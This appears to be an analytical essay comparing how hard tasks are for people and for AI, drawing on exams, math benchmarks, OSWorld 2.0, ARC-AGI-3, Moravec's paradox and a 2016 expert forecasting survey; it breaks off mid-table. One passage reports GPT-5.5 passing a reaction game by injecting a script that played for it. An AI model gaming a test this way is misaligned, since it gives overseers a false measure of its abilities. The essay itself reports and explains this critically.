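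The best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 13% that October and 38% in March 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it had become too easy to measure further progress. Part of the final jump must come from the corrections. Even so, when AI reached half of Tiers 1–3, it could already solve more than a third of Tier 4, and a tester who had waited until then would have had only about six months' notice before saturation.

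The next step up in human difficulty is a problem that no mathematician has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) selects 68 unsolved conjectures from a public list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), which fits the order that human difficulty predicts. However, the set includes only problems that were still open in August 2026, which excludes any that AI had already solved, so the score is probably lower than it would be on a random sample of problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

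## Test questions that students find hard and language models get wrong

Exams measure precisely how hard each question is for people, because hundreds or thousands of students try it. But these measures are much worse at predicting which questions language models get wrong than human completion time is at predicting model success on METR's software tasks. On four exams in a 2025 study, the rank correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was 0.13 to 0.39. One reason is that strong models now answer nearly every exam question correctly, which leaves few errors to predict.

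Researchers have also asked models to judge how hard questions are for students. This ability is separate from answering the questions correctly, so a model may judge a question to be hard for students and still answer it easily.

### How exams measure difficulty

The simplest measure of a question's difficulty is the share of students who answer it correctly. Like the solve rate of a contest problem, this share depends on who takes the test.

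Item response theory separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of the students. For multiple-choice exams, test designers often use a three-parameter version, which Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, write in this form:

chance of a right answer = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

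Here, a is the question's discrimination, and c is the chance that a student with no idea of the answer guesses correctly. If c is 0.2, a student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 60% chance of answering correctly, compared with 50% if c is 0.

To measure difficulty for AI in the same way, Li and colleagues fitted the simpler Rasch model to the right and wrong answers of 21 language models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5. If every test taker tries every question, a question's difficulty in the Rasch model depends only on how many get it right, so with 21 language models there are only 22 possible difficulty values.

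### Questions that models get wrong

The tests in this study were the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge reading test for learners of English, and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The SAT questions have only a label for student difficulty (easy, medium or hard).

| Test | Questions | Rank correlation between student and model difficulty | Share of all questions that at least 90% of models got right | Same share among the third hardest for students |
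|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 76% | 70% |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.31 | 36% | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 46% | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 55% | 32% |

By the rough bell-curve formula, ranking questions by how hard students find them would put about 37% of pairs in the wrong order for models on SAT mathematics and about 46% on the medical exam, compared with 50% for a random ranking.

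Models solve many questions that students find hard and rarely fail those that students find easy. On each of the four tests, most models failed no more than 1.3% of the third of questions that students found easiest. Student difficulty is therefore a good predictor of most models' success on easy questions but a poor predictor of their failure on hard ones.

Säuberli and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, because counting right and wrong answers ignores how close the model came to a mistake. They tested 18 openly available models on 1,053 questions in reading, US history and economics, and adjusted the models' confidence to resemble that of students as closely as possible. The correlations with the share of students who answered correctly were still mostly weak. The highest, 0.32 to 0.56, were for the easiest of the four levels of the Cambridge test.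 On some history questions for fourth-graders, several models were more confident about those the children found harder.

Students and models can also do badly on the same material for different reasons. On Brazil's national school-leaving exam, ENEM, both do worse in mathematics and natural sciences than in other subjects. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures Within the Framework of Standardized National Exams in Brazil* (2024) doubts that difficulty for students is the main influence on the models' results. The models of the time struggled with multi-step reasoning, which most questions in those two subjects require. Difficulty for students might therefore predict a model's weakest subjects without predicting which questions it gets wrong within them.

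### Right order, wrong level

Suppose students and models found exactly the same questions hard. A student's chance of a right answer could still be a very bad estimate of a model's chance. In the Rasch model, greater ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every question, as in this invented example:

| Typical student | Model 3 units more able | Model 6 units more able |
|---|---|---|
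| 90% | 99.4% | 99.97% |
| 70% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 90% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 69% | 97.8% |

The order of the questions is the same in every column, but the student's 10% chance of success on the last question is 59 percentage points lower than the first model's, so it would be a poor prediction of how that model does.

GPT-3.5 provides a real example. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, gave exam questions to six models and found that difficulties calculated from GPT-3.5's answers had a correlation above 0.8 with those calculated from people's answers. According to Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, the rank correlation was 0.87, but the typical error was 1.9 units on questions whose difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. (The typical error here is the root-mean-square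 error, the square root of the average squared error.)

Ranking tasks correctly by difficulty may be enough to choose a precursor task. To predict whether a particular system can already do the dangerous task, a tester also needs the right level of difficulty, which requires comparing some AI results with human ones.

### Why near-perfect scores weaken the correlation

In the last column of the invented example, the model hardly ever fails, so a tester who ran it once on each question would probably see no difference between the questions. Leading models now fail this rarely on many exams.

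Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, tested 13 models on 24 exams from 2019 to 2024. The questions came directly from the exam authority and are not freely available, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. In the first of the two written licensing exams, students averaged 71% on questions without images, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.6%. These questions included 128 that at most 30% of students answered correctly. GPT-5.4 got all but one of the 128 right.

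Such high scores limit the correlation even if human difficulty predicts a model's errors perfectly. If a model tries each question once, its results have only two values, right and wrong, and all the right answers tie. Suppose that a model's errors fall exactly on the questions that students find hardest. If p is the share of questions it gets wrong, and no two questions are equally hard for students, then

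highest possible rank correlation = √(3 × p × (1 − p))

| Model's score | Highest possible rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.52 |
| 95% | 0.38 |
| 99% | 0.17 |
| 99.6% | 0.11 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results hardly vary, so a correlation of 0.1 between human difficulty and its errors would be close to the best possible result. The same correlation would suggest that human difficulty is useless for predicting the errors of a model that scores 50%. Removing the short tasks from METR's data had a similar effect on the correlation, but it did so by narrowing the range of human difficulty.

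The few remaining errors are also a poor sample. Gemini 3.1 Pro made only 12 errors on the 3,227 questions without images in the first exam. If the official answers to three questions were wrong, those three could account for a quarter of the model's errors.

Including weaker models gives researchers more errors to study, but the result is then weaker evidence about the strongest models. Cirkel and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.32 and 0.33 between difficulty for students and difficulty for models on the two exams, close to those for the Cambridge test and SAT reading.

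They also looked at the questions that at least two of the leading models got wrong, 93 in the first exam and 323 in the second. Only 12 and 40 of these, respectively, were among the questions that at most 30% of students had solved, but chance alone would have produced only about 4 and 20. At least two leading models were therefore two to three times as likely to miss a question that was very hard for students as an average question. Difficulty for students helps to predict the models' errors, but most of the questions these models got wrong were not among the hardest for students.

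Near-perfect scores cannot explain all the weak correlations. In the study by Li and colleagues, models did better on SAT mathematics than on the Cambridge test, yet the correlation was higher for SAT mathematics. The kind of question probably affects the correlation too. A rare medical fact is hard for a student to remember, but it may appear many times in a model's training data.

A low correlation on an exam that current models nearly always pass is weak evidence against human difficulty as a predictor. It is also no evidence that human difficulty would predict success on harder tasks. Testers could use questions that the models still often fail, or measure something other than correctness, such as how much text a model needs to reach a solution, as Holmes and Schmitt did for Project Euler.

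### What models judge to be hard for students

In a separate part of their study, Li and colleagues showed the 21 models each question together with its correct answer, and asked how difficult it was. They then compared these judgements with the real student difficulties:

| Test | Rank correlation from models' errors | Rank correlation from an average model's judgements | Rank correlation from the best judge |
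|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models' errors match student difficulty even less well than their judgements of difficulty do. This is true of the models that judge difficulty better, but the average model's judgements match it no better than the pooled errors do. Models that answer more questions correctly are not always better at judging difficulty. GPT-5 outscored GPT-4.1 on all four tests, but its judgements had an average correlation of 0.34 with student difficulty, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4.1.

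A model's judgements of difficulty are also poor predictors of its own errors. On average, a model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For GPT-5, the figure was 67%. A tester therefore can't replace a trial run by asking a model how hard a question is.

Models rated most questions on the Brazilian exam as easier than they were for students. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from 1 to 10, and compared the ratings with official difficulties calculated from students' answers. All ten models underestimated difficulty on average, most by about one point and OpenAI's o3 by about three. With the best prompt wording for each model, the highest rank correlation between a model's ratings and the official difficulties was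 0.37.

Adding the same number of points to all of o3's ratings reduced its typical error from 3.5 points to 1.8. The rank correlation stayed at 0.21, because adding a constant cannot change the order of the ratings, which is much harder to correct than their overall level. Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced an even smaller typical error, 1.2 points, without distinguishing any hard question from an easy one. A small typical error is therefore not evidence that a model can rank questions by difficulty.

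When models imitate students, their answers often vary too little. Zhou, Liu and colleagues had eight model setups answer 15 problems on subtracting fractions as a typical student would, 536 times each, to match a group of 536 real students. In seven of the eight setups, the simulated students' abilities varied less than half as much as the real students' did. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different sets of answers, compared with 267 among the real students. Its answers put the questions in roughly the right order of difficulty (rank correlation 0.82), but its share of right answers was 23 percentage points too high. Gemini 3.0 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, was 44 points too high, and its rank correlation was only 0.33. Some weaker models scored lower than the students.

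More detailed instructions helped. When the researchers specified which of five skills each simulated student had mastered, matching the proportions among real students, Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of right answers was only two points too high and its rank correlation rose to 0.89. However, they took those proportions from the real students' answers, which nobody has for a new exam. When they assigned skills at random, the share was 19 points too low. The study also covers only 15 questions on one topic.

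### Questions that graders disagree about

Researchers have also compared human difficulty with AI results on the task of grading students' work. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) measures human difficulty by how often human graders disagree about an answer's score. Hardy combined 890 results from studies in which language models graded schoolchildren's short answers to ten questions. The measure of agreement is 1 for identical scores and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it counts large differences more heavily than small ones.

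Agreement among human graders did not predict how well models agreed with them (estimated effect 0.00, 95% interval −0.27 to 0.28). Ten questions are too few to rule out a relationship, and at least a weak one might be expected because a model cannot agree closely with two graders who disagree with each other. Models did worse on reading questions than on science questions, which Hardy attributes to the need to understand meaning in children's irregular writing.

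Hardy's result concerns how hard an answer is to grade, which can differ from how hard the question is to answer. If every child writes that the Sun orbits the Earth, the question was very hard for the children, but any two graders will agree that the answers are wrong. A question about a character's feelings may be easy to answer acceptably but hard to grade, because the scoring rules are vague. Grader disagreement is therefore no substitute for the share of students who answer correctly, and the result does not show that that share fails to predict AI success.

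### Errors on easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) found that human difficulty predicted AI errors well on average, but that models also failed very easy questions. The researchers tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task: additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and changes to pieces of text. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 according to how often people expected an average person to fail it. Most of those people were not experts, and the ratings were not based on exam results.

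Models succeeded less often as expected difficulty rose, but the researchers found almost no difficulty level at which a model could be trusted never to fail. The one partial exception was science, where GPT-4's results were almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions of any kind. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 much more on medium and hard questions than on easy ones. The study did not include models that reason at length before answering or use outside tools.

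Newer models fail much less often on exam questions, but the German results do not establish a range of difficulty in which they make no errors. Most of the leading models' remaining errors were not on the questions that students found hardest. Of the 93 questions in the first exam that at least two leading models got wrong, 81 were solved by more than 30% of students. On average, 56% of students answered the 93 questions correctly.

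Whether a question includes an image can matter more to a language model's accuracy than how hard students find the question. In the first German exam, students got 29% of the questions without images wrong and 36% of those with images. Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.7% of the questions without images wrong and 17.5% of those with images. It got 3.1% wrong among the questions without images that students found hardest.

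## Tasks easy for people and hard for AI, and the reverse

Language models' trouble with exam questions that include images is a small example of a pattern AI researchers noticed decades ago. Computers often fail at things any child can do, such as recognising objects and picking them up, and succeed at things most adults find hard. Such cases exist, but lists of them make them seem more common than they are. The largest gaps are between fields, such as writing software and operating a computer through its screen, and some have closed within months.

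### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as adults, but very hard, and perhaps impossible, to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old child. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. It applies to chess-playing robots, which can choose a move more easily than they can physically move the piece.

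Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had up to a billion years to become good at sensing and moving, and the human brain handles both without conscious effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are still bad at it. On this account, mathematics feels hard because human brains do it clumsily, not because it requires a lot of computation.

A skill's age cannot be the whole explanation, because communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) therefore adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have greatly helped an animal survive and reproduce. He also argues that evolution can only have shaped the brain's general design and the way it learns, because human genes cannot store the skills themselves. The genome holds about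 400 megabytes of information, while he estimates that describing the brain's connections would take 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much.

Erdil also suggests that people misjudge these skills because they tend to call a task hard when the best performers are far better than typical ones. Mathematics seems harder than seeing or walking because mathematicians differ enormously in ability, while nearly everyone sees and walks well. Solve rates have the same weakness, since a test that everyone passes has a solve rate of 100% whether the skill behind it is trivial or took evolution hundreds of millions of years to refine.

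From this, Erdil infers that AI should first master the tasks on which equally trained people differ most. In December 2024 he expected AI to automate much of software engineering and the abstract parts of research before car repair, plumbing or surgery. Progress in software and mathematics since then fits his prediction, but Erdil calls his account speculative, and other explanations imply much the same order.

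### Training data and the cost of checking

One of those explanations, which Erdil combines with his own, is the amount of training data available. AI systems can learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, including huge amounts of published code, but there is no comparable record of how plumbers use their hands. Language is recent in evolutionary terms and very well documented, so evolution and data both explain why fluent chatbots arrived before household robots.

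Another explanation is that AI does better on tasks whose answers are easy to check. A chess program that plays against itself always gets a clear result, and a computer can easily check code or a numerical answer. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that AI can't write millions of legal arguments and learn immediately which ones are good. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, similarly argues that current reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and get exact feedback. On this view, difficulty for people hardly matters. An olympiad problem with a numerical answer is very hard for people, but its answer is easy to check. Most people can tell whether an apology would calm an angry friend, but checking thousands of apologies would be slow and expensive.

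How to close a gap depends on which explanation applies. If AI lags because the brain learns more efficiently, closing the gap requires better algorithms, but if the problem is a lack of data or feedback, a company can record the work or build a simulator.

The history of computer vision suggests that hardware matters as well. AI became much better at recognising objects around 2012 and 2013, even though sight is among the oldest skills and, on the evolutionary account, should be among the last that AI masters. According to Narayanan, researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but nobody had yet run them on graphics chips.

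### The cases nobody mentions

Narayanan's main objection is that nobody has ever tested the paradox. Researchers quote examples from two of the four possible combinations and ignore the others:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing tic-tac-toe, judging how bright a picture is | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting share prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

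People rarely write about computers playing tic-tac-toe, and few serious researchers work on problems that look hopeless. AI's inability to play football is interesting because people can play it, and web search is interesting because it is useful.

Noticing mostly the surprising tasks can make a positive correlation between human and AI difficulty look negative. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 1,000 tasks, 400 are easy for both people and AI, 400 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people, and 100 are easy only for AI. The correlation is 0.6. If people notice all 200 surprising tasks but only a tenth of the other 800, the correlation among the tasks they notice is −0.43.

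The forum post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* notes that Moravec probably didn't quite mean that tasks hard for humans are generally easy for computers and vice versa, though many people today read his paradox that way. That general claim is wrong for software, hacking challenges and school exams, where AI on average does worse on the tasks that people find harder. Moravec's narrower claim about perception and movement holds up better against this objection, since it requires only that AI's abilities in those areas lag behind its reasoning. But Narayanan's criticism is also limited, because he doesn't count the tasks in each cell either, and there is no agreed list of all tasks from which to draw a fair sample.

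### Computer work in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0*, from June 2026, compares how difficult tasks are for people and for AI when the work requires vision as well as reasoning. Its 108 tasks require an agent to operate a computer through screenshots. One task is to file a travel expense claim using emails, bank records, a policy document and an earlier claim.

Two annotators recorded how long each task would take a skilled person, as a range such as 10 to 30 minutes. The researchers used the midpoint of the range or, if the annotators disagreed, the geometric mean of the two midpoints. They measured difficulty for AI by the average partial credit that five models earned. They classed a task as hard for agents if this average was below 0.3 and easy if it was above 0.7, and they describe these cut-offs as illustrative.

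| Human completion time | Tasks (inferred) | Share hard for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 9 | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 61 | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 38 | 76.3% |

The task counts follow from the percentages, because only one division of the 108 tasks would produce them. Only one of the nine shortest tasks was easy for agents, and four were hard. *OSWorld 2.0* treats this as an exception to an otherwise clear relationship, but nine tasks is a very small sample. The true share of such tasks that are hard for agents could plausibly be anywhere between 14% and 79%.

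The short tasks are probably also unusual. The researchers wanted long workflows, so they were more likely to include a task that takes a person less than half an hour if something else made it demanding. One booking task has an advertisement that drifts across the screen. A person can close it without thinking, but an agent chooses where to click from a screenshot, and the button has moved by the time it clicks. The test software also waits three seconds after every action, which must make moving targets even harder to click. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from how the agent is connected to the computer.

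An agent can sometimes avoid the part of a task that is easy for people and hard for AI. In a browser game that requires quick reactions, GPT-5.5 reached the passing score by adding a script to the page that read the picture and pressed the keys. Judged by score alone, the game no longer appeared hard for the model, but the model was no better at reacting to what it saw.

Agents' effort followed human time more closely than their success did. They finished within 150 steps in 20.8% of cases in the shortest group and never in the longest. The share that took 301 to 450 steps rose from 18.9% to 42.9%. (These shares probably count runs, since they don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks.)

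*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that METR's findings about human time carry over only partly to computer use. That depends on how one measures success. The share of tasks that agents completed in full, without any partial credit, fell sharply with human time:

| Human completion time | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 24% | 20% | 12% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 19% | 19% | 14% |
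| 90 to 137 minutes | 17% | 17% | 8% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Over 163 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5's drop in success from the first row to the fourth corresponds to a success-duration slope of roughly 2.5, compared with about 2 in the worked example of METR's curve. This estimate is rough because GPT-5.5 completed only one task in the fourth row. As a check, if GPT-5.5 completes 24% of half-hour tasks and the slope is 2, it should complete about 77% of two-minute tasks. Leading agents complete 79–83% of the first version of OSWorld, where the median human time is about two minutes.

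The time a task takes people therefore seems to predict AI success within computer use about as well as it does within software, but AI time horizons are much shorter in computer use. The same calculation gives GPT-5.5 a 50% horizon of about eight minutes for computer use, while METR measured about 12 hours in software for Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly older model. These results may already be out of date, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model of that name, released in September 2026, as the world's best at using a computer.

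### Horizons in other fields

Twelve hours is 90 times as long as eight minutes, which is within the 40- to 100-fold gap that METR's January 2026 note gives for visual computer use. METR found similar time horizons in mathematics and software.

On a curve with a slope of 2, a factor of 40 to 100 lowers a 50% chance of success to 2–4%. If a tester knew that a model completes half of all one-hour software tasks and used that rate to predict its success at an hour of clicking through an unfamiliar program, the prediction would be badly wrong, even if the human times were measured exactly.

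According to the same note, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two hours in software but only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. This fits Moravec's paradox, since most adults would find making coffee far easier than two hours of programming. Coffee is a single chore, however, so the figure is weak evidence about housework in general.

Some tasks are hard for people and easy for AI, and these gaps can be just as large. Erdil notes that many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them fairly accurately. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than three hours just to read the text. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, mentions texts that would take most people days to read. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1% on the test he cites, which hides information in long artificial conversations.

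A tester could add enough text to make such a search take people a week, but it might become only slightly harder for AI, as long as the text still fits into the model's memory. The 50% horizon for searching would then depend mainly on how much text the tester included, and would not indicate how well the model does a week of programming.

Ho gives chess as a historical example. METR's method, applied to chess, would have given computers of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or even days, although this estimate relies on a speculative conversion of playing strength into human thinking time. Anyone who took chess as typical of mental work would have predicted 30 years too early that computers could do a day's office work.

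### An inversion that closed in six months

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to be new to every player. Each game shows coloured cells on a 64-by-64 grid and accepts a few keys or clicks. The games have no instructions, words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. People can finish most games in a few minutes.

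Humans can solve 100% of the games, according to the foundation, whereas the best AI system scored 0.5% at release in March 2026. The human figure is 100% because the foundation tested each game on members of the public and kept only those on which people did well enough. It doesn't mean that every person solves every game.

The two percentages also measure different things. An AI system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with the median for people who completed the same level, so a system that solved every game but took many more actions than that would score well below 100%.

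By summer 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but it failed at games that ordinary people solve in minutes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this failure to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations, the model solved all six levels.

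In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With those features, the model scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier score of 7.8% came from the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The fair comparison is therefore with Astra's 62.7%, which is still eight times as high, and not with the 99.9% that some news reports used.

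With the memory features and maximum reasoning effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Once a model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to win.

In early summer, AI was failing the ARC-AGI-3 games, but a model could already solve an open mathematical problem. A safety tester who expected AI to manage children's puzzles before research mathematics would have wrongly concluded from those failures that AI was still far from solving such a problem.

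### How long the gaps have lasted

Many of the best-known gaps have closed, some of them recently and fast:

| Task | When AI was far behind people | When AI caught up or came close |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining objects in photographs | 1950s, when computers could already multiply ten-digit numbers | 2010s |
| ARC-AGI-1, grid puzzles that take people about 30 seconds | 2019 | From late 2024 |
| First version of OSWorld, on which people score about 73% | Spring 2025 (best AI 42.5%) | By June 2026 (79–83%) |
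| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
| Making coffee | 1988 and before | Still behind in January 2026 |

The next gap may last longer than a few months, because the dates for the benchmarks start when someone published a test, not when the gap began. AI had never been able to play games like those in ARC-AGI-3, and the six months cover only the time after researchers could measure the failure and companies could work on it. Averaging the closed gaps also gives too short a length, because it leaves out gaps that remain open, such as most housework.

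When AI catches up with people on a benchmark, its score may also overstate its progress in the underlying skill. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models have been trained, deliberately or not, on many puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. While solving one such puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours by the benchmark's number code, which the prompt had not mentioned. A model trained on similar puzzles can score well without being equally good at unfamiliar ones. ARC Prize also warns that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world.

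An AI system's failure at a task people find easy is weak evidence that it will still fail next year. For this reason, Narayanan warns against taking comfort from slow progress in robotics. Experts expect many physical milestones to come late, but computer vision once seemed just as far off.

### Benchmarks built from AI failures

Every version of ARC-AGI aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", in the words of *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). When AI catches up, the ARC Prize Foundation builds a new version around what AI still can't do. This is a form of adversarial selection, which means choosing test items because current AI fails them. Often the designers also require that people succeed. For *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), 407 people attempted 1,848 puzzles, and the designers left many of these out of the final set.

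A benchmark chosen in this way is full of inversions by design, and can't show how common they are elsewhere. Suppose that a designer tries 1,000 tasks on people and on an AI system, with these invented results:

| | AI succeeds | AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| **People succeed** | 700 | 50 |
| **People fail** | 50 | 200 |

People and AI each succeed at 75% of the 1,000 tasks, and their outcomes match on 90% of them. If a benchmark designer keeps only the 50 tasks in the upper right cell, people score 100% and AI scores zero. Keeping only the 50 in the lower left reverses the scores. Either result would be accurate for the tasks included, but neither would reflect the correlation of 0.73 between human and AI success across the full set.

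Adversarial selection can also create apparent progress. Suppose that, for 20 of the 50 tasks, the AI system succeeds half the time but happened to fail when the designer tested it. On a second attempt, the same system would solve about ten of them, and its score would rise from zero to about 20% without any improvement. Designers can reduce this effect by running each system several times before they choose the tasks.

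Most benchmarks select to some degree for tasks that AI fails, because a test that every model passes has little use. METR says it mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two. It tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and AI, but acknowledges that choosing tasks models can't yet do could bias its results.

Researchers would have to choose tasks before seeing how AI does on them, and keep those that turn out to be easy or hard for both people and AI, to estimate how common inversions are. The MIT study of workplace tasks came close to doing this, but its selection rules left out most of the physical and visual work where AI would do worst compared with people if Moravec was right.

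## Expert predictions of the order of AI milestones

In a 2016 survey, machine-learning experts predicted when AI would reach each of 32 milestones it had not yet reached, from winning at poker to proving new theorems. By mid-2023, AI had reached 11 of them. Among the pairs of milestones whose order was known by then, the experts had ranked about two-thirds correctly, compared with half for a random ranking. But nearly all of this advantage over chance came from one milestone they expected very soon and four they expected decades later. Their ordering of the other 27 was no better than chance.

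### How the 2016 survey worked

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of those contacted, 352 (21%) responded. Each respondent saw four of the 32 milestones, chosen at random, so some milestones got as few as 24 answers. A milestone counts as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could reach it within a year if it chose to.

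Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for each milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that each milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, lists the median answers to both questions in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The median answer to the 50% question gives a forecast date directly. For writing a high school history essay that would earn high grades, it was seven years, or 2023.

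To combine the two halves, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, giving a smooth curve of how the chance of success grows over time. They averaged the curves and took the year when the average reached 50%. For the essay, this gave 9.6 years instead of seven.

The two questions produced different forecasts, though they should have produced the same ones. Respondents to the first question gave a song good enough for the US Top 40 a 50% chance within ten years, while respondents to the second gave it only 27.5%. The wording can also reverse the order of two milestones. Answers to the first question put the essay three years before a robot that can assemble any Lego set, but answers to the second gave Lego a 57.5% chance within ten years and the essay only 25%. Some of this is probably noise, since only about 20 people answered each version of the essay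 question.

### Scoring the dates

In February 2023, Levermore (2023) compared the forecasts with what AI had achieved. He judged that AI had reached ten milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that the experts had expected about nine by then, so they had predicted the overall pace of progress well.

He also calculated the forecasts' Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Levermore used the experts' chances for 5.5 years after the survey, to allow for the extra year in the definition of "feasible", and rounded them down to the nearest percentage in the question. The published medians reproduce his result:

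| Forecast chance, rounded down | Milestones | Reached | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 20 | 6 | 5.00 |
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 | At most 0.04 |

The total is about 6.8, and dividing it by 32 gives 0.21. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, an uncorrected copy of the same post, gives 0.19 because Levermore later changed two verdicts. He first counted beating the best players of the video game StarCraft 2 as reached and explaining an AI's moves in computer games as not reached, then reversed both. The StarCraft change made no difference, since a 50% forecast adds 0.25 to the total either way. The explanation milestone had a forecast of 10%, so its squared difference rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to the average.

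Levermore found that the experts' score of 0.21 would have been worse if all their dates had been later by a factor of 1.5 (0.27) or earlier by the same factor (0.29). Applying his rule to the published medians gives 0.25 for the earlier dates, not 0.29, but this is still worse than the actual score.

These comparisons test whether the dates were right on average, not whether the experts knew which milestones would come first. A forecaster who knew only that AI would reach about nine of the 32 milestones, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the experts, without ranking the milestones.

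Levermore checked the order by randomly reassigning the forecasts among the milestones. The reassigned forecasts scored 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas of AI would advance fastest. But he did this only once, and his draw was unusually bad. The average score over all possible reassignments is about 0.27. Between 5% and 12% of reassignments would score at least as well as the real forecasts, depending on how one rounds the four lowest chances.

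### Counting pairs in the right order

A more direct test is to check, for each pair of milestones, whether the one the experts expected first came first. In his June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander gives the year AI reached each milestone and warns that such judgements are hard and subjective. The table combines his dates with the median answers to the 50% question.

| Forecast | Reached by June 2023 (year) | Not reached by June 2023 |
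|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Win the World Series of Poker (2019) | |
| 2020 | | Beat the best players of Angry Birds |
| Mid-2020 | Sort images of unfamiliar objects into classes (2021) | |
| 2021 | Learn to sort very long lists of numbers (2022); answer simple factual questions better than an expert (2022) | Beat the best StarCraft players; beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play |
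| Mid-2021 | | Fold laundry |
| 2022 | | Provide telephone banking |
| 2023 | Write a high school history essay (2023) | Translate as well as a fluent amateur |
| 2024 | | Recognise an object after seeing one picture of it |
| Mid-2024 | | Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played |
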